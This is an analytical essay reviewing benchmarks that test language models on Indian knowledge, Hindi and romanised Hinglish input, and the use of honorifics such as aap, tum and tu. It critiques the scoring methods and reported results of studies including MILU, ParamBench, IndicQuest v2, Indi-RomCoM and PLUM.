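Strict criteria don't always produce low scores. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes 300 questions on Indian law, history, health policy, farming and state government. A model grades each answer against four criteria. The Indian model Sarvam-M came first with 60.0%. The paper partly attributes this to the model's feel for regional traditions and "festive moods", although festivals are not one of the five subjects. Still, the score suggests that OpenAI's choice of questions matters as much as its marking.

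### Questions from Indian exams

Experts are expensive, and India's competitive exams already provide thousands of questions on Indian subjects. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions from websites that republish old exam papers, and *ParamBench* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses official papers from two difficult national exams. Two other sets test facts about India without starting from Hindi. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) draws on websites about Indian culture, and *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses textbooks and exam guides.

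| Set | Questions in Hindi | What the model has to produce | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 14,837, of which 115 are translations | One of four options | GPT-4o, 78.6% in Hindi |
| ParamBench | 17,275 | One letter | Gemma 3 27B, 56.4% |
| SANSKRITI | None; the questions are in English | One of four options | GPT-4o, 87% in English |
| IndicQuest v2 | 3,471, all machine-translated | One to five words | Gemma 4 31B, 66.9% in Hindi |

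MILU covers 41 subjects in 11 languages, including English. One question is about how much money a government scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Kisan Samman Nidhi, gives small farmers, and another is about the waves that FASTag, India's electronic toll tag, uses. Others are ordinary school questions with Indian names, such as one about what percentage of his 12,000-rupee income Shyam saves. Where a language had fewer than 100 questions on a subject, Verma and colleagues filled the gap with machine translations from English. The translations make up more than four fifths of the Punjabi questions but less than 1% of the Hindi ones.

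GPT-4o scored 78.6% in Hindi and 81.8% in English. Since the questions mostly differ between the two languages, the gap doesn't measure how much worse GPT-4o is at Hindi. Comparing subjects is more useful. Across languages, open models did better on science and technology than on the arts, social sciences and law, where Indian content matters most. The best model built specifically for Hindi followed the same pattern, scoring 48.5% on health and medicine and 35.7% on the arts and humanities.

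In 2024, most of those Hindi models scored only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) later reported 48.3% on MILU's Hindi questions for a small model trained from scratch in Hindi and English.

ParamBench is harder. Most of its questions come from UGC-NET, an exam for people who want to teach at a university or start a PhD, and the rest come from the civil service entrance exam. Software extracted the text from the printed papers, four people corrected its mistakes and entered the official answers, and a subject expert checked their work. About 60% of the questions are plain multiple choice. In the others, the model must match two lists, put events in order, find a false statement or judge whether one statement explains another.

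Maheshwari and colleagues tested 16 open models. The scores of the best, Gemma 3 27B, ranged from 90% on current affairs to 36% on music, with 48% on law. Each question has four options, so 36% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The music questions include separate sections on Karnatak music, the classical tradition of southern India, and on the songs of the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore. Most native Hindi speakers would also do badly on these. The study did not test any commercial models, so its results are of little use for judging ChatGPT or Gemini.

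Neither ParamBench nor MILU shows how well a model uses Hindi. ParamBench's instructions are in English and tell the model to reply only in English, with a single letter. For the open models on MILU, Verma and colleagues didn't ask for a reply. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the four options, given the question, and counted the most probable option as its answer.

The exam papers have two other weaknesses. Many national exams in India print each question in both English and Hindi, and the Hindi may be a translation, often in the very formal, Sanskrit-based style of government documents. The papers and their answers have also been online for years, so models may have been trained on them even if, as Maheshwari and colleagues believe, no earlier benchmark study had used their collection.

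### Facts about India that began in English

SANSKRITI has 21,853 questions on festivals, food, costume, history and a dozen other topics, covering every Indian state. Forty people wrote them using Wikipedia, travel and culture sites, and the Times of India. The questions are in English, and Maji and colleagues list a multilingual version as future work. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless describes SANSKRITI as a test of reasoning in Indian languages. A buyer who relied on that description could mistake a high score for evidence of good Hindi.

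GPT-4o averaged 87%, but some of the questions are easy. One type asks which country a custom belongs to, and in a test about India the answer is presumably nearly always India. Questions that asked for the state were the hardest, and GPT-4o got 80% right. Models tended to do well on Delhi and Maharashtra and badly on Bihar, Jharkhand and the north-eastern states. Hindi is an official language in Bihar and Jharkhand, which together have well over 100 million people.

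The Hindi questions in IndicQuest v2 are machine translations from English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated English question-and-answer pairs from the books and then checked them. Three people reviewed the pairs that were left and rejected 20–25% of them, and GPT-5.4 Mini translated the remaining 3,471 into 19 Indian languages. Because every language has the same questions, IndicQuest v2 can show whether a model that answers a question correctly in English can also do so in Hindi, which IndQA and MILU can't.

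Jain and colleagues compared two models of similar size this way:

| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | 66.9 | 166 more |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7 | 38.6 | 353 fewer |

Sarvam 30B's large loss in Hindi is surprising, because the model comes from an Indian company and had extra training on Indian languages. The grader, another language model, marked an answer wrong if it was in a different language from the question. Some of the 353 may therefore be correct answers in English, and the scores don't separate these from real mistakes. A user who asked in Hindi might not mind much if a date came back in English, but would mind if an explanation did. Gemma 4's improvement is harder to explain. The grader was an older Gemma model and might have been lenient, but that wouldn't explain why it was more lenient in Hindi.

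Some of the results for other languages look wrong as printed. For example, Gemma 4's score of 69.3% on the 233 Assamese art questions doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct answers. The Hindi scores for both models pass this check in every subject.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest in English, at 86.9%, 25 points ahead of the next model. It also wrote the questions and approved the answers, so its lead is partly a result of how the test was made, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The opposite happened with IndQA, where OpenAI's models helped remove the questions they could answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 29.7% on IndQA. GPT-4o's results also vary widely, from 20.3% on IndQA to 78.6% on MILU in Hindi and 87% on SANSKRITI. A company could quote any of these scores as a measure of its model's knowledge of India, but the score would depend mostly on how the test was built.

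### Knowing about India and answering in Hindi

Results for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 27B suggest that knowing about India and being good at Hindi are partly separate abilities. Sarvam-M did better at conversation and following instructions in NVIDIA's Hindi tests, but Gemma beat it in all 21 subjects on ParamBench. Sarvam-M is Mistral Small 3.1 with further training on Indian languages, yet it scored lower than Mistral in 16 of the 21 subjects. The extra training may have improved its Hindi but doesn't seem to have taught it much about India.

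The comparison is imperfect because NVIDIA let Sarvam-M reason before it replied, while ParamBench required only a letter as the answer. Still, someone deciding between these models for a Hindi service would choose differently depending on which test they looked at.

The tests often ask for a different kind of knowledge from what a person needs when asking about a loan scheme or a village council. Law is one of the weakest subjects on IndicQuest v2, and one of its sample questions asks when an amendment defining "electronic record" took effect. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord needs to know which office to go to and what to bring, not the date of an amendment. IndQA's experts, who wrote about everyday life and law for their own regions, had more freedom to ask such practical questions.

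India also has no single culture for a model to know. Researchers wrote 611 questions about everyday practices, such as the most common gift for new parents, for *Common to Whom?* (2026) and put them to people in five regions of India. They recorded where people within a region agreed and where the regions differed. Hindi speakers live in several of those regions, so a Hindi test that accepts only one answer where the regions differ would mark some of them wrong about their own customs.

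*BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of language resources for India, recommends that future tests measure more than factual recall and report separate scores for different scripts, mixed language, spelling variation and colloquial usage. MILU and ParamBench can't score replies this way because the models they test don't write any Hindi. IndicQuest v2 checks the language of an answer, but its five-word answers are too short to show whether a model has chosen *aap* or *tum*, or whether its writing sounds natural or bureaucratic. IndQA collects full replies, so it could score these features wherever an expert had written a criterion for them.

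## Controlled experiments on romanised and mixed Hindi

IndQA has different questions in Hindi and Hinglish, so its scores can't show how much mixing Hindi with English lowers a model's performance. In a controlled experiment, researchers can measure this by writing one question in several ways, giving every version to the same model and comparing the scores.

Indi-RomCoM is one such experiment. Das and colleagues tested 19 models on its 700 English items and their 8,400 mixed versions.

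### Measuring how mixed a sentence is

Researchers often use the code-mixing index, which *MUTANT* (2023), a paper on a Hinglish dataset, defines as

100 × (1 − words in the most common language ÷ all words that belong to a language).

Names, abbreviations and hashtags don't count. With two languages the index can't exceed 50, which it reaches when each language supplies half the words.

Das and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the share of English words they replaced with Hindi ones. The two measures disagree most when a sentence is nearly all Hindi. The table compares them on a sentence that *Multilingual Controlled Generation And Gold-Standard-Agnostic Evaluation of Code-Mixed Sentences* (2024) shows at five stages of mixing.

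| Version | Code-mixing index | English words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| This fact is based on possibility. | 0 | 0% |
| Yah fact possibility par based hai. | 50 | 50% |
| Yah fact possibility par adharit hai. | 33 | 67% |
| Yah fact sambhavna par adharit hai. | 17 | 83% |
| Yah tathya sambhavna par adharit hai. | 0 | 100% |

A higher level in Indi-RomCoM therefore means more Hindi, not necessarily more mixing.

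Both measures only count words, so shuffling a sentence into nonsense leaves its score unchanged. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava, 2021) uses ten Hinglish datasets to show the limits of such measures. The counts can also be wrong in romanised text. One Hindi sample in Indi-RomCoM begins "Waise, yeh the three U2 pilots". Here *the* is probably the Hindi word for "were", but a program could easily count it as the English article.

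### How much Hindi the prompts contain

Das and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replace words in a fixed order, and then used software to put the Hindi into Latin letters. The level they call 25% changes only terms central to the task, such as "causation". The 50% level adds connectives such as "but" and everyday nouns such as "person", and the 75% level adds grammatical words and whole predicates. Numbers and names never change. In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) recommend rules like these for benchmarks because such rules guarantee a given amount of mixing, although they produce stiff sentences.

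On average, the 25%, 50% and 75% levels replaced 25%, 29% and 36% of the English words, so the two higher levels fell well short of their labels. Even the 75% level replaced just 15% of words in mathematics problems and 9% in product reviews. In the task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 25% level replaced 0.4% of words. The sample Hindi mathematics problem at the 50% level has Hindi words only in its worked solution, not in the question.

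### What happened to the scores

The scores below are averages over seven tasks and four languages (Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil), with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the share of answers that Das and colleagues classified as English when the prompt was mixed.

| Model | English prompts (%) | "25%" level (%) | "75%" level (%) | Total drop (points) | Answers in English (%) |
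|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 7.5 | 35.9 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 8.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 2.2 | 99.7 |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 | −4.3 | 92.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost about a ninth of its English score, while Mistral 3B, a small model, lost almost half. Sarvam-30B had extra training on Indian languages but lost slightly more than Claude.

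Claude's score dropped by 7.5 points in total, and 5.3 of those were already lost at the lightest level. Measured by the actual amount of Hindi rather than the labels, the decline was steady. Claude lost about two points for every additional 10% of words replaced, both up to the lightest level and beyond it.

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 4B did better on mixed prompts than on English ones. The Hindi words probably didn't help, because the 14B model's English score seems unusually low. It is 20 points below that of Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model.

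The scoring program may have failed to recognise some of its English answers. TamilLLaMA, a model trained for Tamil, also scored slightly higher on mixed prompts.

Other rows are plainly wrong. Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B have the same figures, to the decimal, in every column for both accuracy and answers in English. Three different models wouldn't produce that, so at least two of the rows are probably copies.

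Das and colleagues compare the four languages in a chart without numbers, in which Hindi scores highest and Gujarati lowest. They give numerical Hindi accuracies only for two Llama models that they trained on mixed prompts. These models gave the exact reference answer about 70% of the time in Hindi and over 99% in Bengali and Tamil, which reverses the order in the chart. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, also got 98.5% of the mathematics problems right, which is implausibly high for its size. Each problem exists in 12 versions, so the model may have trained on other versions of the problems in its test.

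Mathematics had the highest scores on mixed prompts, up to about 80%, and sentiment had the most consistent ones. Word analogies and toxicity detection scored lowest, with most models under 50%. But Das and colleagues don't give English scores for each task, so a low score may just mean that the task is hard. The mathematics task also contained very little Hindi. For toxicity, they write that they mixed only the label and explanation, not the harmful text, although their printed sample is in Hinglish. The low toxicity scores are therefore weak evidence that models miss abuse in Hinglish.

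Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised most scores by several points but hardly changed the gap. Claude scored 74.6% in English and 67.6% at the heaviest level, a drop of 7.0 points.

### Falling back into English

Das and colleagues count an answer as a fallback into English if more than 70% of its words are English. Claude's fallback rate rose from 31.4% at the lightest level to 40.6% at the heaviest. Airavata, a model built for Hindi, had the lowest average rate, at 16.5%.

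These rates may be misleading. Das and colleagues describe using a program that identifies the language of each word, but a note on their trained models describes counting plain Latin characters instead, and warns that romanised Hindi will therefore be counted as English. If the main experiment also counted characters, Llama 3.1 8B's 99.7% could include good romanised Hindi, and Airavata's low rate could mean that it often replied in Devanagari. Several tasks also require a label such as "1", which isn't in any language.

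Newer models can avoid English when the prompt asks them to. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) gave four models 142 English exchanges to rewrite in romanised Hindi. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never returned the English response unchanged, and Qwen3.5-35B did so three times. This measure is narrower than the 70% rule and doesn't cover the quality of the Hindi, which native speakers judged separately.

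### Would anyone write these sentences?

Das and colleagues asked native speakers to rate the mixed sentences from 1 (unnatural) to 3 (natural). They report how far the raters agreed but not the ratings themselves. Agreement alone doesn't show that the sentences were natural, because raters could agree that every sentence was unnatural. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For Hindi it was 1 on paraphrases, sentiment and inference, and 0 on analogies and mathematics. Such extreme values can arise when raters see very few sentences, or when one of them gives every sentence the same rating.

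The order of replacement is a bigger problem. At the lightest level, a technical term such as "causation" becomes *karya-karan* inside an English sentence, whereas Hindi speakers usually keep the English term and put Hindi around it, as in the question about the loan. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024) criticises an earlier dataset on related grounds, because replacing words in a parallel sentence covers only some of the ways people mix languages.

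Replacing Hindi words with English ones can also break idioms. *CodeMixBench* (Sheokand and Sawant, 2025) rewrote 1,140 programming tasks in romanised Hinglish, keeping either 60% or 90% of the replaceable words in English. One task involves finding a file whose name matches a pattern. The Hindi for "to match" is *mel khana*, where *khana* alone means "to eat". The 90% version replaces *mel* with "matching", giving *pattern se matching khati hai*, roughly "eats matching with the pattern". A programmer would say *match karti hai*.

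OpenCoder 8B, a small programming model, solved 50.9% of the tasks in English, 51.3% in the 60% version and 39.0% in the 90% version. The Hinglish in the 90% version is closer to English than that in the 60% version, so the amount of Hindi can't explain the drop, but broken phrases might.

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mix languages within factual questions in several ways, then asked native speakers to rate the results out of 5. Romanised Hinglish scored 4.54 for naturalness when it followed Hindi grammar and 3.89 when it followed English grammar. Across all the languages in the study, models did slightly better on the questions with English grammar. A benchmark built on English sentences may therefore make Hinglish look a little easier than it is.

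### False answers in Hindi and Hinglish

Indi-RomCoM has no plain Hindi version of its prompts, so it can't separate the effect of Hindi from the effect of mixing. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) includes plain Hindi prompts. Three small open models answered questions about a passage using only that passage. Singh counted an answer as false, or a "hallucination", if it overlapped too little with a reference answer.

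| Model | False in English (%) | False in Hindi (%) | False in Hinglish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5 | 96.7 | 94.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | over 99 | over 99 |

Singh made each of the 2,242 Hinglish items by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a Hindi item with English ones, aiming for 40%. Mixing in English words made almost no difference to Llama, whose rates in Hindi and Hinglish differ by only 0.2 points. The other two models already failed nearly everything in Hindi and had little room to get worse. Singh concludes that the gap is mainly between English and Hindi.

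The size of that gap is much less certain. The instructions were in English and didn't specify a language for the answer. A correct answer in English would share no words with a reference in Devanagari, so it would count as false. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this kind of scoring can matter. It tested 14 open models in Hindi, English and three other Indian languages. The average score rose from 0.23 to 0.385 out of 1 when wrong-language answers were checked against a reference in the same language and near matches were accepted.

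The Hindi and English questions also don't fully match, since nearly half of the Hindi ones come from a set with no English version and may be harder. Some of the gap is surely real, because Llama 3.1 8B also scored 28 points lower in Hindi than in English on IndicIFEval. But a rate of 97% or 99% probably reflects the scoring as much as the models.

Singh mainly wanted to see whether a simple classifier could detect false answers from a model's internal activity. A classifier trained on Hindi answers also worked well on Hinglish. But if many answers were labelled false only because they were in English, the classifier may have learned to detect an answer's language instead of its truth.

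### Cause and ordinary use

Comparing versions of a question can show that the wording caused a drop in score only if the versions differ in one respect. Winata and colleagues come close to this for script by writing the same Hinglish questions in both Devanagari and Latin letters. GPT-4.1 scored 40.1 in English, 37.35 with the Hindi in Devanagari and 37.38 with it in Latin letters, so the script made almost no difference. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, scored 22.3 in English, 17.8 with Devanagari and 14.6 with Latin letters. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with Latin letters than with Devanagari. Romanisation therefore lowered scores for some of the models tested, but not for all of them.

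Adding English words may not do much harm either. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) inserted them into Arabic, German, French and Chinese test questions, and scores often rose or barely changed. The study didn't include Hindi, but its results fit Singh's comparison of Hindi with Hinglish. For weaker models, the main difficulty may be Hindi itself. Testing this properly would mean asking the same questions in English, Devanagari Hindi, romanised Hindi and natural Hinglish, and accepting a correct answer in any of these forms.

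Even that experiment wouldn't show how often an assistant fails its users. Indi-RomCoM gives word analogies the same weight as mathematics, but few people ask an assistant for both equally often. Real users make typing mistakes and leave out context, but they can also rephrase a question when the first answer is poor. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real health messages and found that they scored up to 24 points lower on romanised ones. That study used different models and a different task, but it is a reason not to treat Claude's 7.5 points as an upper limit.

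## Politeness: honorifics in text collections and in model output

An assistant can list the right documents for a loan, in the customer's own script, and still offend her by calling her *tu*. Software that measures politeness in English would miss this. In 2013 Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier on English requests between Wikipedia editors, and classifiers of this kind rely on words such as "please" and "thanks" and on hedges such as "perhaps". A Hindi version of that list would score *Kripya tu yeh form bhar, dhanyavaad* ("Please fill in this form, thank you", with the intimate "you") above *Aap yeh form bhariye*, which is what a bank clerk would say. The clerk doesn't need to add "please", because the ending *-iye* already makes the request respectful. *Kripya* is also rather stiff and appears mostly on public notices.

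### Cues that English scoring leaves out

The full list of politeness cues in Kumar's study of Hindi blog comments has eight entries.

| Cue | Hindi example | Closest English |
|---|---|---|
| Set phrase | *dhanyavaad*, *kripya* | "thank you", "please" |
| Particle after a name | *Sangeeta ji* | "Ms", though *ji* also follows first names |
| Subjunctive verb | *shamil karen* | "if you would include" |
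| Conditional sentence | *yadi aap aise karte* | "if you did it this way" |
| Suggestion | *karna chahiye* | "should do" |
| Ability | *kar sakte hain* | "can do" |
| Softener | *zara*, *thoda* | "just", "a little" |
| Honorific pronoun and verb | *aap bataiye* | None, since "you" has one level |

An English scorer has rough equivalents for most of these rows but none for the last, which matters most when an assistant talks to a stranger. Politeness cues can also be misleading. One commenter's rebuke, that "Anonymous brother" shouldn't get so angry, contains both *chahiye* and a friendly *bhai* ("brother").

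Kumar trained a classifier on about 18,000 comments labelled for politeness and tested it on 2,566 others. Using single words alone, it matched the annotators' label 75.5% of the time. Adding word pairs and the eight cues raised this to 77.6%, or about 54 more comments. The gain is probably small because the single words already include *aap*, *ji* and *dhanyavaad*. There was also little room to improve, since the score was already close to the rate at which the two annotators agreed.

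The annotators saw one comment at a time, often without knowing whether the writer was addressing an elder, a friend or a stranger, so they could recognise an honorific but couldn't always tell whether politeness required one.

### Who gets respectful forms on Wikipedia

Biographies make this easier to study, because the reader knows who the person is. "She is a doctor" can be *vah chikitsak hai* in Hindi, or *ve chikitsak hain* to show respect. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* uses just over 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each of Hindi and Bengali, each about a single person, deity, animal or fictional character. GPT-4o labelled the forms in each article's opening paragraph.

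GPT-4o found respectful forms in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. On a sample of 100 articles per language, its labels matched those of native speakers 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali. Most of the Bengali errors seem to be respectful forms that GPT-4o missed, so the real difference between the languages may be larger.

Hindi Wikipedia also uses respectful forms more often for men than for women. They appear in about 82% of articles about men and 68% of articles about women. In Bengali, the figures are about 88% and 85%. Malala Yousafzai, for instance, is referred to with respectful forms in Bengali but not in Hindi.

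The gap in Hindi remained in a statistical model that included age, fame and whether the person came from the same culture as the readers. The model did not include profession, which could explain part of the gap if the women with Hindi articles are more often actors and the men more often politicians.

A plain form isn't always a mistake. Hindi editors tended to use plain forms for children, foreigners and people with bad reputations, such as Reginald Dyer, the British officer responsible for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. The 77.9% figure describes what these editors do, not what a model should aim for, and it would differ for other kinds of text. The researchers avoided newspapers because they use respectful forms for almost everyone, and social media because cricket fans drop those forms when their team loses.

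### What six models wrote about people

The researchers then gave six models a description of a person or figure, including age, gender and fame, and asked for a paragraph. Some prompts supplied a name, while others told the model to invent a fictional character. For the translation tasks, the model wrote its paragraph in English and then translated it. The paper's introduction mentions "formality settings", but its prompts don't specify a formal or casual style. The paper gives the number of people and figures as 1,000 in some places and 10,000 in others.

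The table shows the percentage of Hindi paragraphs with respectful forms, again as labelled by GPT-4o.

| Model | Written in Hindi, named | Written in Hindi, invented | Translated, named | Translated, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 80.8 | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 94.7 | 37.9 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9 | 58.7 | 49.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 67.9 |
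| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9 | 96.4 | 64.0 | 83.5 |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 35.1 | 75.0 |

For named people, five of the six models used fewer respectful forms when translating than when writing directly in Hindi. The average share of respectful forms fell from 66% to 45%, and the share for Krutrim-2, from an Indian company, fell by half. English "he" and "she" don't show a level of respect, so a model translating them may pick the plain *vah*. This matters for companies whose assistants draft in English and translate the result.

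Translation can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral showed the opposite pattern. All six models also used more respectful forms when translating paragraphs about invented characters than paragraphs about named people. Perhaps the characters they invented were more admirable, but the percentages don't measure that.

The paper's discussion of these results swaps the two Wikipedia figures and compares Hindi output with 86.6%. This makes the models look less respectful in Hindi than they were, and makes Qwen look clearly the best at matching Wikipedia. Qwen's average distance from the correct figure of 77.9% is 13.3 points over the four tasks, barely better than Gemma's 14.0 and GPT-4o's 14.6.

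A model could exactly match the overall use of honorifics in a text collection and still choose the wrong forms for individuals. When writing about named people in Hindi, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards respectful forms for men, while GPT-4o, Llama and Krutrim-2 leaned towards them for women. The models therefore didn't all copy the gender gap on Hindi Wikipedia. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

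### Do deferential prompts get better answers in Hindi?

A separate line of research looks at how politely the user speaks to the model. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, introduced PLUM, a set of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Each language has 100 prompts of each of five types:

- friendly ("Could you please help me understand…")
- deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but could you…")
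- challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know…")
- condescending ("You probably do not even understand…")
- direct ("Explain quantum entanglement.")

Five models answered every prompt under three conditions: with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one. That produced 22,500 replies. The Hindi quality scores, out of 1, don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that deferential, indirect prompts work best in Hindi, or the claim in its text that they always beat the other types.

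| Model | Friendly | Deferential | Challenging | Condescending | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 0.419 | 0.512 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.571 | 0.515 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.476 | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.577 | 0.544 | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3 | 0.506 | 0.630 | 0.579 | 0.550 | 0.558 |

Deferential prompts scored highest for only Claude and Llama, and they scored lowest for GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek scored highest when the user was condescending. Averaged over the five models, deferential prompts scored 0.017 higher than direct ones, but only about 0.003 higher without Llama. The paper's statistical test gives a p-value of 0.485 for prompt type in Hindi, which means that differences at least this large would appear almost half the time even if politeness had no effect.

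The quality score has problems of its own. It averages eight automatic measures, and several of them come from tools built for English, including the checks for grammar, relevance and toxicity. Readability comes from the Flesch formula:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Those constants suit English. With no earlier conversation, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 0.84 for readability in Hindi and 0.47 in English. The gap probably reflects how the software counts Hindi syllables and sentences more than it reflects the writing.

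On challenging prompts with no earlier conversation, GPT-4o mini's replies scored 0.05 for toxicity in English and 0.70 in Hindi. It's hard to believe that the model became so abusive in Hindi when explaining science and economics, so the English detector probably doesn't process Devanagari properly. Toxicity alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the average English and Hindi quality scores.

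The grammar check may erase the distinction between plain and respectful verbs. It uses BERT, an older language model, and the checker's usual release strips accents before processing text. In Devanagari this removes several vowel signs, so है (*hai*) and हैं (*hain*) both become ह. In a sentence about one person, respect can be the only difference between those two words.

Another of the eight measures, "depth", jumps between 0 and nearly 1 for no obvious reason. Mehta and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini did 8.9% better in Hindi after a polite conversation than after none, but almost all of that gain comes from depth.

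Finally, the five prompt types don't control for honorific level. "Explain" must be *samjha*, *samjhao* or *samjhaiye* in Hindi, so even a bare command expresses some degree of respect. The present evidence doesn't show that apologising to a chatbot gets better answers in Hindi. A better experiment would change only the verb form and ask Hindi speakers to rate the answers.

### How a model addresses the user

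PLUM doesn't score whether a reply uses *tu*, *tum* or *aap*, and the Wikipedia study covers only third-person references to people. The study leaves out "you" because the right choice depends so much on the relationship between speaker and listener. An assistant, however, has to make that choice in nearly every conversation.

In *BaatCheet*, a study of dialogue translation, Dasari, Bodana and colleagues (2026) built a collection of informal conversations in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. They told their translators to choose pronouns and honorifics to fit the speakers' relationship, and senior linguists sent back translations that didn't. The researchers warn that their automatic metrics don't fully capture honorific pronouns. Grading with a language model may not solve this. Across all the languages tested, two model graders' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.70 for accuracy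 but only about 0.34 for informality.

Their editing records give limited evidence of how consistently models use pronouns. Native speakers corrected samples of model-written conversations for faults such as pronouns that changed between turns, wrong gender agreement and stiff or awkward phrasing. In the Hinglish set, they changed all 49 conversations and 66% of the turns. In conversations generated from Hindi news, they changed 34 of 49 conversations and 28% of the turns. The counts don't separate pronoun errors from other corrections, so they don't show how often the models switched between *aap* and *tum*.

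Other conversational tests could measure such slips but don't report them. MT-Bench-Hi, from Kamath and colleagues, includes follow-up questions but focuses on context, accuracy and following instructions. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of conversations in Indian languages, had people rate ten conversations in each language and script for fluency, coherence, engagement, natural code-mixing and overall quality. Hindi scored 4.0 out of 5 in Devanagari and 4.4 in Latin letters. A conversation could get a decent average on those scales even if one speaker switched from *aap* to *tum* halfway through.

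Translation is again a likely source of honorific errors. *Pragyaan* (2025), a paper on training data for Indian languages, counts honorific markers among the features that hold a text together, and warns that direct translation from English often breaks those links. English uses "you" throughout, so a translator working one sentence at a time may not keep the same Hindi form from one sentence to the next.

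A model can also choose the right pronoun without understanding the social situation. For *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write questions about implied meaning in four Indian languages. In one Hindi example, a woman answers an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try"). Hindi speakers understand this as a polite refusal, but the models predicted that she would come.

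On the Hindi questions about social norms, all five models scored 90% when they could choose from four interpretations. When they had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither, they scored between 22% and 44%, where guessing would give about 33%. Each percentage seems to rest on only nine or ten questions, which is too few to rank the models. Still, the gap between the two formats suggests that offering a list of options makes a model look more socially aware than it is.

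### Gender in the verb

Hindi verb endings often mark both respect and gender, so a model can get one right and the other wrong. *Kya aap online apply karna chahte hain?* ("Do you want to apply online?") is respectful but assumes the user is a man. *Kya aapko online apply karna hai?* means nearly the same thing and can be addressed to anyone.

Hindi can also leave out gender that English makes clear. "She wrote the letter" and "He wrote the letter" both become *Usne chitthi likhi*, because the verb agrees with the letter. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) studies this loss in fluent translations, including ones that use honorific grammar. Rewarding visible gender everywhere would push models towards clumsy Hindi, but a test of fluency alone would miss translations that dropped information the reader needed.

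A sensible test for an assistant would accept a neutral question when the user's gender is unknown and expect the right form once the user has revealed it, as a woman might in her first message by writing *main loan lena chahti hoon* ("I want to take out a loan", with a feminine verb). The test could also check whether the assistant's own verbs are consistent, since switching between *sakta* ("can", masculine) and *sakti* (feminine) from one reply to the next makes it sound like two people.

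### What a fair test would specify

Unlike a question about loans, a question about honorifics has to state who is speaking to whom. It also has to state which honorific levels are acceptable. The examples below are invented.

| Speaker and listener | Levels the test might accept |
|---|---|
| A bank's assistant to an adult customer | *aap* |
| A study assistant to a teenager who writes casually | *aap* or *tum*, kept throughout |
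| The user to a younger brother, in a message the assistant drafts | *tum* or *tu* |
| The user to their mother, in a message the assistant drafts | Whichever the family uses |
| A villain to the hero, in a story | *tu*, perhaps *tum* |

The last three rows are included because a model could get full marks on customer service items alone by always using *aap*. It would then write a villain who makes threats in the polite language of customer service. For the message to a mother, the model may need to ask the user which pronoun to use, because some families say *aap* to her and others say *tum* or *tu*. *Tu* can also be warm. In one of the Punjabi examples in *VakyArth*, an elder uses *tu* to tell a younger relative that they look thin. All five models interpreted this as mockery, but Punjabi speakers hear concern.

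Copying the user's own level of politeness can also go wrong. A customer may say *tum* to a shop assistant and still expect *aap* in return, and some people will treat a chatbot the same way. But if a user asks the assistant to use *tum*, the test should count *aap* as a failure to follow instructions.

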